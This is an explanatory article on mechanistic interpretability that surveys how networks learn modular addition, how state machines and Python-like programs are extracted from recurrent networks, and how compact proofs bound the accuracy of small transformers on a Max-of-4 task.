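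The loss of the network restricted to its key frequencies is low enough to show that it gets every test pair right. When a network answers wrongly, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that pair is at least 0.69. A single mistake among the roughly 8,900 test pairs would therefore raise the average loss to about 8 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the measured value. By the same argument, the original network and the formula also get every pair right, so they are Top-1 equivalent on these pairs, although their logits differ.

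The formula has a lower loss than the network it came from, probably because it leaves out remnants of memorisation. The history of training supports this explanation. The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but its test loss did not fall suddenly until after about 9,400. In between, the key frequencies were growing, and deleting all the others made the half-trained network more accurate. The late improvement came when weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar explanation of grokking, in which a memorising mechanism and a generalising one compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

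Four more training runs produced networks that used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, the number of layers, p and the type of regularisation. The cosine formula described some of the networks that generalised much better than others, explaining between 64% and 99% of the variance in their logits.

These networks learned only modular addition, and a large language model may do cyclic sums differently. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, instead of a separate circle for each.

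### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method above the clock algorithm, because it adds angles. They found another one by changing the architecture slightly. If we fix the attention weights so that a and b always count equally, attention can no longer multiply waves together. It can only average the two points on the circle, which gives their midpoint:

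cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to tell which line, or pizza slice, the midpoint is in. But the midpoint's direction gives half the angle we want, and the factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because

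|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

doubles the angle and gives the same result for opposite points. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, as in the two-neuron network from the first section. The resulting logits are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Zhong and colleagues prove that any sum of multiples of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) if swapping a and b leaves the sum unchanged. The factor therefore appears in any network that only adds the two points before its ReLU layer.

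The factor makes the right answer hard to distinguish when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 is the centre, but the sums are 8 and 10. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and their logits are then nearly equal for all c. In the example with p = 5 and k = 1, the factor for 2 and 4 is 0.309, which reduces the right answer's lead from 0.691 to 0.214. For 3 and 3, which have the same sum, the factor is 1 and the lead stays at 0.691.

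Several circles can make up for this, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network with p = 59, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain values of a − b. Its accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. A clock network needed only three circles for 100%.

They also blended the two architectures by varying how much the attention weights could depend on the input. Networks tended to learn the pizza when these weights were mostly fixed and the clock when they could vary more with the input. Wider networks switched to the clock only when the weights could vary even more. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some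 of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

So networks with the same task and perfect accuracy can use different algorithms, and even the logits can be misleading. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, fitted both formulas to the logits of a network with fixed attention. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%, although the main part of the computation was the pizza. The reason is that each neuron also responds weakly to a wave of twice its main frequency, which contributes a multiple of

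−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term favours the right answer where the pizza algorithm's main term is weakest. The total looks much like the output of the clock algorithm.

### Are they really different algorithms?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the distinction between clock and pizza networks. The paper groups the neurons of trained networks by frequency and examines the inputs to the ReLUs in each group. In a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, more than 99% of the variation in these inputs lay in two dimensions, where the points formed a filled disc, as in the pizza network. In a true clock, the points would lie on the edge of a circle.

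They prove that two shapes are possible if each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b and the two phases have the same distribution. The shape is the pizza's disc if the phases are equal and a torus (the surface of a ring) if they are independent. Trained networks almost always met these conditions, and they conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common method, at a more abstract level. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining the groups singles one out, approximately as in the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

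This weakens the claim that the two architectures learn unrelated algorithms, but the networks still differ in ways that matter for a proof. The right answer's logit depended strongly on a − b in the pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, and much less in the clock network. A proof that the right answer always has the highest logit must cover the input pair with the smallest margin over the next-highest logit. An argument that assumes the same margin for every pair with a given sum would fail for the pizza network.

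### Why training finds waves

A network could solve the task without waves, for example by memorising the table. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use the margin to explain why training favours waves. The right answer's lead on an input is its score minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and the margin is the smallest lead across all inputs. Larger weights give larger margins, so margins should be compared only between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem states that as the penalty on large weights becomes very small, the margin of the best solution approaches the largest possible for that size.

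The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, one each for a, b and c. Its average contribution to the right answer's lead is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three lists. The limit on weight size limits the sum of the squared strengths. Suppose a neuron has strength 1 at a single frequency in each list, so its contribution is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. If we split each list equally between two frequencies, every strength falls to 1/√2 and the contribution falls to 2 · (1/√2)³, or about 0.71. The contribution is therefore largest when each neuron uses a single frequency.

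The full theorem assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons, a particular measure of weight size, and training on all p² pairs. Under these conditions, every network with the largest margin consists of single-frequency neurons, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Morwani and colleagues prove an analogous result for some non-cyclic groups.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used five frequencies where the theorem would predict all 56. That network has a different architecture and was trained on only 30% of the pairs. ReLU networks with an ordinary weight penalty came close to the predicted pattern, but only around 90% of a typical neuron's squared strength was in one frequency. The theorem also identifies the best solution but doesn't prove that training reaches it.

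More recent work studies the training process. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that waves appear one after another in a network with squared activations. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how frequencies compete inside each neuron. With small random starting weights, every neuron contains a little of every frequency, and at first each frequency grows independently. A frequency grows fastest when the phases of its input and output waves are well aligned, and growth also improves the alignment, so one that starts out strong and well aligned outgrows the others. He and colleagues prove this for squared activations and compare it to a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

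A single neuron's output also contains unwanted waves that depend on its phase. These waves cancel if the network has many neurons with evenly spread phases at every frequency. He and colleagues derive the resulting total for squared activations. Up to a common scale, every answer gets −1, the right answer gets a further p/2, and the answers 2a and 2b each get a further p/4. In the example with p = 5, a = 2 and b = 4, the scores for c = 0 to 4 are −1, 1.5, −1, 0.25 and 0.25. The false peaks at 3 and 4 come from a squared version of the pizza factor.

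A ReLU network trained with p = 23 kept 100% accuracy when ReLU was replaced with |x| or x² without retraining. Replacing ReLU with x reduced accuracy to 4.1%, about the same as guessing. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, these results suggest that only the |x|/2 term matters.

Their analysis represents the weights as waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes that waves are important, and instead uses statistics of the training data to derive how frequencies are selected.

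Training doesn't always leave a neuron with a single frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) considers a network with one ReLU neuron. Suppose the neuron is on only for the input (0, 0), and its output weights favour the wrong answers. Training lowers its activation until it switches off, and it then stays off because no input produces a gradient. In the symmetric case, its weights are spread equally over all frequencies, so each frequency has 2/(p − 1) of the total. Random starting weights lead to this failure with a probability above zero. One neuron can't solve the task anyway, so the result isn't evidence against waves in wide networks, but anyone proving that training finds waves can't assume that every neuron will settle on one.

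### What remained unexplained in 2023

The early accounts described the waves that enter and leave the ReLU layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed products of waves at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with expressions raised the loss by only 3%, but the expressions were fitted to the neurons' recorded outputs, not derived from the weights. Zhong and colleagues gave a simple circuit with absolute values, but the circuits in their trained networks were more complicated. They ran the layer on every input to confirm that it doubles the angle.

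With p = 113 there are only 12,769 input pairs, so checking them all was easy. But the formula didn't yet reduce the computation needed to prove things about the network, because verifying the ReLU layer still required brute force. In 2024, Yip and colleagues removed the need for brute force in pizza networks by treating the layer's sum over neurons as numerical integration.

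## Turning recurrent networks into Python code (2024)

People found the formula for modular addition by inspecting networks by hand. For recurrent networks, researchers have automated most of this work, and the result is a program that runs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory. At each step it computes

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

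where xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ the new hidden state and yᵢ the output. A program with a loop works in the same way, with variables in place of the hidden state.

### State machines from the 1990s to 2022

Suppose a network has to report whether it has seen an odd number of 1s so far, a task known as parity. A state machine for this needs two states, "even" and "odd". It switches states when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. A network's hidden state can take infinitely many values, but in a well-trained network these values may form two groups that correspond to the machine's two states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls this assumption the "clustering hypothesis".

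In 1992 Lee Giles and colleagues published a method for extracting state machines from recurrent networks. In 1996 Christian Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the hidden state into q equal intervals and treated each cell of the resulting grid as a state. To find the transitions, they started in the cell containing the initial hidden state, fed in each symbol, noted which cell the network moved to, and repeated this from each new cell. A standard algorithm can then merge states that produce the same outputs for any further input.

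Omlin and Giles used networks with eight hidden numbers, but with 50, even q = 2 gives 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. Other researchers grouped the hidden states with a clustering algorithm instead, but the user must choose the number of clusters in advance. With too few clusters, the machine merges hidden states that behave differently.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) start with a single cluster and split it only when the network's behaviour requires it. They use L*, an algorithm that learns a state machine from the answers to two types of question. The first is whether the network accepts a given string, which they answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed machine is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which string the two differ. The second question is probably intractable,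 so they approximate the answer by comparing the proposed machine with the current clusters.

Suppose strings u and v lead to the same cluster but to different states of the proposed machine. L* proposes the smallest machine consistent with its observations, so there must be an ending s for which the machine accepts one of the strings us and vs and rejects the other. Running the network on us and vs settles the conflict. If the network disagrees with the machine on either string, that string is a counterexample and L* has to revise the machine. Otherwise the network also distinguishes u from v, so the cluster was too coarse and has to be split.

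This method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds for each of seven small languages that researchers use as a standard benchmark. With a 30-second limit, it recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of 54 networks trained on larger random languages. When Weiss and colleagues tried the 1996 grid method, it didn't produce a complete machine within 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) also succeeds on all seven benchmark languages, by merging the states of a larger machine.

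The counterexamples were useful in themselves. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as email addresses or not, but the method soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistake in 400 seconds. The network had learned something too complicated for a small state machine, and the extraction ran out of time.

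Even when the method finishes, the machine may not be exactly equivalent to the network. Weiss and colleagues point out that a proposed machine that agrees with the clusters isn't guaranteed to agree with the network.

### Searching for the smallest network

A list of states can be a poor description of an algorithm. For example, a program can add up the last five numbers in a sequence using five variables and a sum. A state machine needs a separate state for every combination of the five numbers, which is 100⁵, or ten billion, states if each is a whole number from 0 to 99.

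*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) describes a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) that looks for such variables. MIPS starts with a task rather than an existing network, and first searches for the smallest recurrent network that can learn the task. Both f and g are small ReLU networks, and five numbers describe the design: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS ranks the about 75 million possible designs by simplicity, giving fewer layers priority over fewer neurons.

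MIPS tries designs of increasing size, training five networks of each, until one network gets every example right in a test batch of 65,536. It then searches backwards for a simpler design that also works. A single hidden number was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, and the most any task needed was 81. To repeat the input from k steps earlier, the network needed k + 1 hidden numbers, one for each input it had to store.

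A small network is easier to turn into a program, but because of the search, we can't infer from the results how well MIPS would work on a larger network that someone trained for another purpose.

### Choosing a better basis for the hidden state

The weights of these small networks still look random. One reason is the freedom to apply any invertible matrix A to the values between linear parts of a network. If f is linear apart from a constant, f(h, x) = Wh + Vx + b, and g starts by multiplying h by a matrix U, then replacing the hidden state h with Ah changes the weights as follows:

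W → AWA⁻¹, V → AV, b → Ab, U → UA⁻¹

Training picks one of these equivalent networks more or less at random, so MIPS looks for a simpler one in five steps:

1. Whitening rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions. This only makes the next step numerically more stable.
2. The Jordan normal form simplifies W. Ideally W would be diagonal, so that each hidden number evolved on its own. Not every matrix allows this, and the Jordan form also permits 1s just above the diagonal, which let one hidden number feed into the next.
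3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains after W is in Jordan form to simplify V, so that each input enters as few hidden numbers as possible.
4. De-biasing removes any part of b that W would multiply by zero at the next step, and adjusts the constant in g to compensate.
5. Rounding replaces any weight within 0.01 of a whole number with that number.

The first three steps are changes of basis and leave the network's function unchanged in exact arithmetic. Rounding can change the function, and so can de-biasing, because MIPS treats some nearly zero directions as exactly zero.

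Computing the Jordan form requires a similar judgement. Take the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0). If δ = 0, the matrix is already in Jordan form and shifts the second hidden number into the first. If δ = 0.0001, its Jordan form is diagonal, with entries 0.01 and −0.01, and no longer resembles a shift. A trained network that should have δ = 0 will have some small value instead, so MIPS uses a generous threshold of 0.7 for ignoring such errors.

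The next table shows the programs MIPS produced for the sum of the last five numbers, with and without these steps. Each program reads an input x, updates all five variables at once, and calculates the output from their new values, then repeats this for the next input.

| | Without the five steps | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | a = 198, b = −11, c = −3, d = 483, e = 0 | all 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
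| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | −d + 483 | a + b + c + d + e |

The second program stores the last five inputs and adds them up. It isn't obvious that the first program computes the same sum, but we can check. If every input is 0, its variables keep their starting values and the output is 0. If we feed in a single 1 followed by 0s, the output is 1 for five steps and then stays at 0. Since the updates contain only sums and constants, these two checks prove that the programs agree on every sequence.

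### Recovering bits and integers

MIPS then turns the hidden states into discrete variables. If they form 2ᵇ tight clusters, it represents each state as b bits. For a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The assignment of bit values to clusters is not known in advance, so MIPS tries every possible assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 4! = 24 assignments for two bits and 8! = 40,320 for three, but about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

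Hidden states that represent integers form a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted and shifted. In an example from Michaud and colleagues, a single hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7.

1. Subtract the first value from the others, which gives 1.5, 4.5 and 6.0.
2. Find the largest number that divides all of these exactly. Since 4.5 = 3 × 1.5 and 6.0 = 4 × 1.5, it is 1.5.
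3. Write the values as 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2.

The hidden number therefore encodes the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value for 3 would be 4.7, which happens not to occur in the data. The offset is arbitrary, because 1.5 × {0, 1, 3, 4} + 1.7 gives the same values.

With two hidden numbers, MIPS uses areas instead of lengths. Suppose the steps between points include (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Pairs of these steps span parallelograms with areas 6, 2 and 3. The greatest common divisor of these areas is 1, so the basic cell of the lattice has area 1, even though no pair spans a cell that small. Adding the first two steps gives (2, 3), and subtracting (1, 1) twice from that gives (0, 1). Subtracting (0, 1) from (1, 1) gives (1, 0), so the lattice is the ordinary grid of integers. In more dimensions, MIPS uses volumes.

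Real hidden states are noisy. If the last value in the first example were 7.71, the differences would include 6.01, and an exact method would give a spacing of 0.01. MIPS therefore ignores remainders below a tolerance. It tries many tolerances and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data.

### Fitting formulas

We can now write f and g as tables that list the new bits or integers for each combination of old ones. MIPS looks for a short formula for each table. For bits, it can always build a formula by listing every combination that gives 1, but it also checks whether the function stays the same when its arguments are reordered. If so, the function depends only on the number of 1s, which often allows a much shorter formula. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it uses the brute-force search from *AI Feynman* to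 try formulas of up to six symbols.

The formulas go into a template with a loop. For binary addition, the resulting program keeps two variables, a and b, which both start at 0. At each step it reads one bit of each number, c and d, and calculates

next_a = b ^ c ^ d

next_b = 1 if b + c + d is more than 1, and 0 otherwise

It outputs next_a, and the two new values then replace a and b.

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", so next_a is 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1. The variable b holds the carry, which is 1 if at least two of the three are 1. Both formulas are symmetric in b, c and d. To add 3 and 1, we enter their bits in reverse order, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The program outputs 0, 0, 1, which is 4. It uses the ripple-carry method, a standard design for addition in hardware that corresponds to how people add on paper.

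### The benchmark

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 hand-picked tasks, such as running sums, parity and simple laws of motion. MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading language model in January 2024, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and 19 remained unsolved.

The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), lists which part of MIPS was responsible for finding the formula in each task. Counting up the results gives this table:

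| Method for finding the formula | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Bits | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Search for a nonlinear formula | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| None suitable | 2 | 0 | 2 |

MIPS solved almost all the tasks that have linear formulas, for which a change of basis can complete most of the conversion to code. It solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks that required searching for a nonlinear formula.

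The overall score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Michaud and colleagues left out every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the score of 32 out of 62 measures how often extraction works after training has succeeded. They also say the benchmark can't show MIPS is better than any language model, because language models can write complicated programs of types that MIPS can't produce.

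The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo was also far from equal. GPT-4 Turbo got one short example of inputs and outputs and three attempts, while the networks trained on thousands of sequences at every step. Its results seem partly due to luck, since it found the formula for the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not for the last two or three. It is also far weaker than today's models.

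### Noise and continuous computation

MIPS failed in two main ways. In the first, the hidden states nearly form a lattice, but noise or nonlinearity distorts it, so the table has a few wrong integers. This happened for the task |current number| − |previous number|. A person could probably guess the formula despite the errors, but MIPS only accepts formulas that fit the table exactly. The researchers suggest extracting the formula from inputs with a smaller range.

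Other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a sequence so far, compute with hidden numbers that vary continuously rather than with discrete states. Rounding these numbers to bits or integers loses information, so MIPS would need to support variables with decimal places.

MIPS also had trouble with modular addition, extracting a program for running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. This may be partly because the networks represent numbers as points on circles, as in the previous section. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds that a recurrent network trained on modular addition also computes with waves. Five evenly spaced points on a circle don't fit on any lattice in the plane, so they would lack the structure that the lattice finder detects.

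### What the Dafny proof covers

Michaud and colleagues want to turn networks into programs because it is much easier to prove things about programs. To demonstrate this, they translated the binary adder by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and added statements about what should be true before, during and after the loop. Dafny then proved that the output always equals the sum of the two inputs.

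They describe this as a proof that the program "correctly adds *any* binary numbers", but the Dafny code requires both inputs to have exactly ten bits. It compares the result with ten-bit addition, which drops the final carry. There are 2²⁰ such pairs, or about a million, so checking every pair would also have worked.

The algorithm itself is correct for inputs of any length, and the proof is short. At every step, the new variables satisfy

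b + c + d = next_a + 2 · next_b

The value of the output bits so far, plus 2ⁱ times the carry, always equals the sum of the first i bits of the two inputs. This is true at the start, when everything is 0, and the equation shows that each step preserves it.

Neither proof applies to the network. MIPS rounds the weights, replaces hidden states with cluster labels and fits formulas to tables, and each of these steps could make the program behave differently from the network. The evidence that they behave alike is that both give correct answers on sampled inputs (match accuracy). This matters if we keep running the network and rely on the proof, but not if we replace the network with the program.

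For example, a network with one hidden number can compute parity exactly with the rule h′ = |h − x|, starting at 0. Suppose training leaves a small error in the weights:

h′ = 1.01 · |h − x|

and the network answers "odd" if h is above 0.5. On sequences of ten bits, h stays within 0.105 of the right bit. The hidden states form two clear clusters, and all 1,024 answers are correct. The natural program to extract is next_a = a ^ x, which is correct for sequences of any length.

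After two 1s, the network's h is 0.0101 when it should be 0. Each 0 that follows multiplies h by 1.01, and after 393 of them h passes 0.5. The network then outputs "odd", although the input contains only two 1s. A proof about the program can't reveal this error, because the program doesn't contain it.

To prove that a network matches its extracted program on sequences of any length, we can draw a region around each cluster and show that every input symbol takes the whole of one region into the correct next region. That never holds here, because errors keep growing. But suppose the network also pushes its hidden number back towards 0 or 1:

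h′ = 1.01 · [ReLU(2|h − x| − 0.5) − ReLU(2|h − x| − 1.5)]

If h is within 0.2 of a bit, |h − x| is within 0.2 of the correct new bit. The expression in square brackets then equals that bit exactly, so h′ is at most 0.01 away from it and errors can't build up. Four queries, one for each combination of two regions and two input symbols, are therefore enough to prove that the network is correct for inputs of every length.

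The binary adder would require 16 queries, one for each combination of four clusters and four pairs of input bits. We would also have to check that g gives the right output throughout each region. These are ordinary verification queries about small ReLU networks, but Michaud and colleagues don't prove any such properties of their networks.

In a recurrent network, rounding errors enter at every step, so the regions would need some margin for them. Rounding can also change the shape of an activation function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

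### How a network becomes a state machine

Some recurrent networks seem to keep working far beyond the sequence lengths they were trained on. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 ReLU neurons to compute the parity of all sequences of up to ten bits. The network then gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000 bits.

To see how this happened, they extracted a state machine after each pass through the training data. At first the machine grew into a tree with a separate state for every training sequence, so the network had in effect memorised them. Then states began to merge. Once every transition led back to an existing state, the machine was finite, and the network's error fell simultaneously for sequences of all lengths.

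Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two nearby hidden states should produce the same outputs for all further inputs. If the first already produces the right output, moving the second closer to it improves the second's output. In their simplified model, two states merge only if they should produce the same outputs after every continuation in the training data. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition.

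The model also predicts that merging needs enough training data and small enough starting weights. Experiments showed a sharp boundary between networks that did no better than chance on sequences of 100 bits and networks that got all of them right. Both kinds had perfect training accuracy, so we can't use training accuracy to tell whether a network contains a finite state machine.

Some states that could have merged never did, so the final machine had many more than two states. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine for parity. Merging two sequences is exact if they lead to the same hidden state, because the network will then give the same outputs for any later inputs. If the hidden states are only very close, the merged machine is an approximation, and the small difference may grow, as it did in the parity example.

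### Other recurrent models and transformers

*Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) converts hidden states into symbols and a look-up table. In a simple network trained on sequences containing the repeated pattern ABCD, the table identified the patterns in the test data perfectly. Researchers at UT Southwestern developed a separate method, deep distilling, which trains a special type of network whose parameters encode an algorithm.

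Some large language models, called state-space models, are also recurrent and update their hidden state linearly, so the changes of basis in MIPS are relevant to them. Michaud and colleagues didn't test MIPS on one, but they point out that modern designs usually make W diagonal with real entries. This rules out rotations and shifts. With fixed weights, each step multiplies each hidden number by its own constant. If the constant is zero, the hidden number depends only on the current input. Otherwise, every earlier input continues to affect it. A single linear layer of this type therefore can't compute the exact sum of the last five numbers, which the shift in the MIPS program makes easy.

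Extraction from transformers needs other methods, because a transformer doesn't pass a single hidden state from one step to the next. When van Rossem and Saxe trained one on modular subtraction, they found no clear merging in its hidden layer, although its attention patterns did merge. *Weights to Code* (2026) trains a transformer whose internal computation is discrete from the start, so there are no continuous states to round afterwards.

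## Proving a model's accuracy from an explanation of its weights (2024)

The Dafny proof covered only a program extracted from a network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) kept the original network and used an explanation of its weights to reduce the computation needed to prove how often it is right.

If a network has finitely many inputs, we can prove its accuracy by brute force, which means running it on all of them. At the other extreme, we can say without any computation that its accuracy is at least 0%, but this bound is vacuous, meaning too weak to be useful. If we run the network on half of the inputs and it is right on all of those, we have proved an accuracy of at least 50%. So when we don't understand the network, the bound we can prove grows in proportion to the computation.

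An explanation should let us prove a bound on a network's accuracy with less computation than brute force. Gross and colleagues look for such compact proofs and use them to grade explanations. If an explanation leaves a lot to check, the proof will be long, and if it doesn't match the network, the bound will be loose.

### The proof template and pessimal ablation

Each proof has two parts:

- a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number
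- a mathematical argument that, for every network with this architecture, the number is no higher than the true accuracy

Running C on a particular network gives the accuracy bound. The argument is short and has to be written only once, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations C performs. The time spent finding the explanation doesn't count towards this length. We don't have to trust the explanation, because if it is wrong about some network, C returns a bound that is low but still valid.

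To reduce the compute C needs, we have to skip some of the network's calculations. Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts it calls unimportant with zeros or averages and checking that the network still works. Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values they could take. If the network still gives the right answer with those values, it must also give the right answer with the real ones.

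For example, suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 over every other answer. If we can prove that the rest of the network changes this lead by at most 3, the network must give the right answer. If we can prove only that it changes the lead by at most 8, we have to count the network's answer as wrong, even if the real change is tiny.

### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

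Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers on a task called Max-of-4, which is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU layer. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The networks were trained on less than 2.5% of these and, on average, gave the correct answer for 99.92% of all inputs.

The networks all work in much the same way:

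1. Attention favours larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its share of the attention by e^1.24, or about 3.4.
2. The network copies what it attends to. A number above about 6 raises its own logit more than any other number's logit.

For the input (3, 17, 20, 12), the number 17 gets about 1/41 as much attention as 20, because 3.44³ is about 41, and the two smaller numbers get almost none. About 98% of the attention therefore goes to 20, which becomes the output. The difficult inputs have numbers just below the largest. For (19, 19, 20, 19), only about 53% of the attention goes to 20.

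The order of the numbers also slightly changes the attention and the output, and the last number has a small effect on the output through a path that bypasses attention.

### Grouping the inputs

The cubic proof reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to roughly 64³. Ignore the effects of order for now, and consider one wrong answer. Let vᵢ be the amount by which the number in position i favours the wrong answer over the right one, let u be the same for the direct path, and let aᵢ be the attention score. The wrong answer's lead is the average of the vᵢ, weighted by attention, plus u. The attention weights are proportional to exp(aᵢ), so the wrong answer loses exactly when

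Σ exp(aᵢ) · (vᵢ + u) < 0

Each position adds its own term to a sum. If we fix the largest number and the last number, the sum is highest when the remaining positions all hold the number with the largest term. We therefore need to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, if the network is right on (3, 3, 20, 12) and (17, 17, 20, 12), it must be right on (3, 17, 20, 12). The proof handles order by assuming the worst possible arrangement of the numbers.

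This takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than the 2⁴⁷ for brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The proof leaves about 790,000 inputs unsettled, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

Sub-cubic proofs can't go through all combinations of three numbers. Instead, they use a gap g for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers. They group all numbers at least g below the largest and assume each affects the output as badly as the worst in the group. This loosens the bound only a little because such numbers get little attention. The proof counts the model as wrong on any input with a number inside the gap. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the gaps were usually between 1 and 5 and excluded about 6.9% of inputs. Finding the best gaps in the obvious way takes longer than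 brute force, but the proof only has to store and check them.

These proofs also have to bound sums without checking every combination of variables. Suppose f is 0 or 10 depending on y, and g depends on both y and z, ranging from −1 to 1 when f is 0 and from −11 to −9 when f is 10. The minimum of f + g is then −1. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, because it combines f from one case with g from the other. The "mean+diff trick" first moves the average of g over z into f, which makes f zero in both cases. What remains of g is at least −1, so minimising separately now gives the correct bound of −1.

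The table shows the average bounds for the 151 networks. "Low-rank" proofs replace a matrix with its few most important directions and bound the rest. "Basic" means the bound on the rest uses only the matrix's largest singular value.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9 |
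| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 67.5 |
| Low-rank attention, basic | 2²² | 28.4 |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3 |
| Low-rank direct path, basic | 2²¹ | 0.0003 |
| Attention without multiplying out its matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6 |

The bound of 0.0003% is vacuous because it covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, probably those with the same number in all four positions.

The proofs below the sub-cubic one use more of the explanation but save almost no computation in total. They reduce the computation needed to check the attention or the direct path, but checking the copying step still requires multiplying out its matrices. Gross and colleagues couldn't avoid this, and they suggest the reason is that they know the network copies numbers but don't know how its matrices do so.

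The savings in computation are much larger for longer inputs. For networks trained to find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Do the bounds measure understanding?

Gross and colleagues tested whether a better explanation gives a better bound by comparing networks using proofs of the same type. The explanation treats attention as depending on a single direction, which represents the size of a number. Networks whose attention was closer to this description tended to have tighter bounds, although in the clearest case this closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation in tightness. Across different types of proof, however, those that use more of the explanation give looser bounds, because they compress the network more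 and greater compression usually loses more information.

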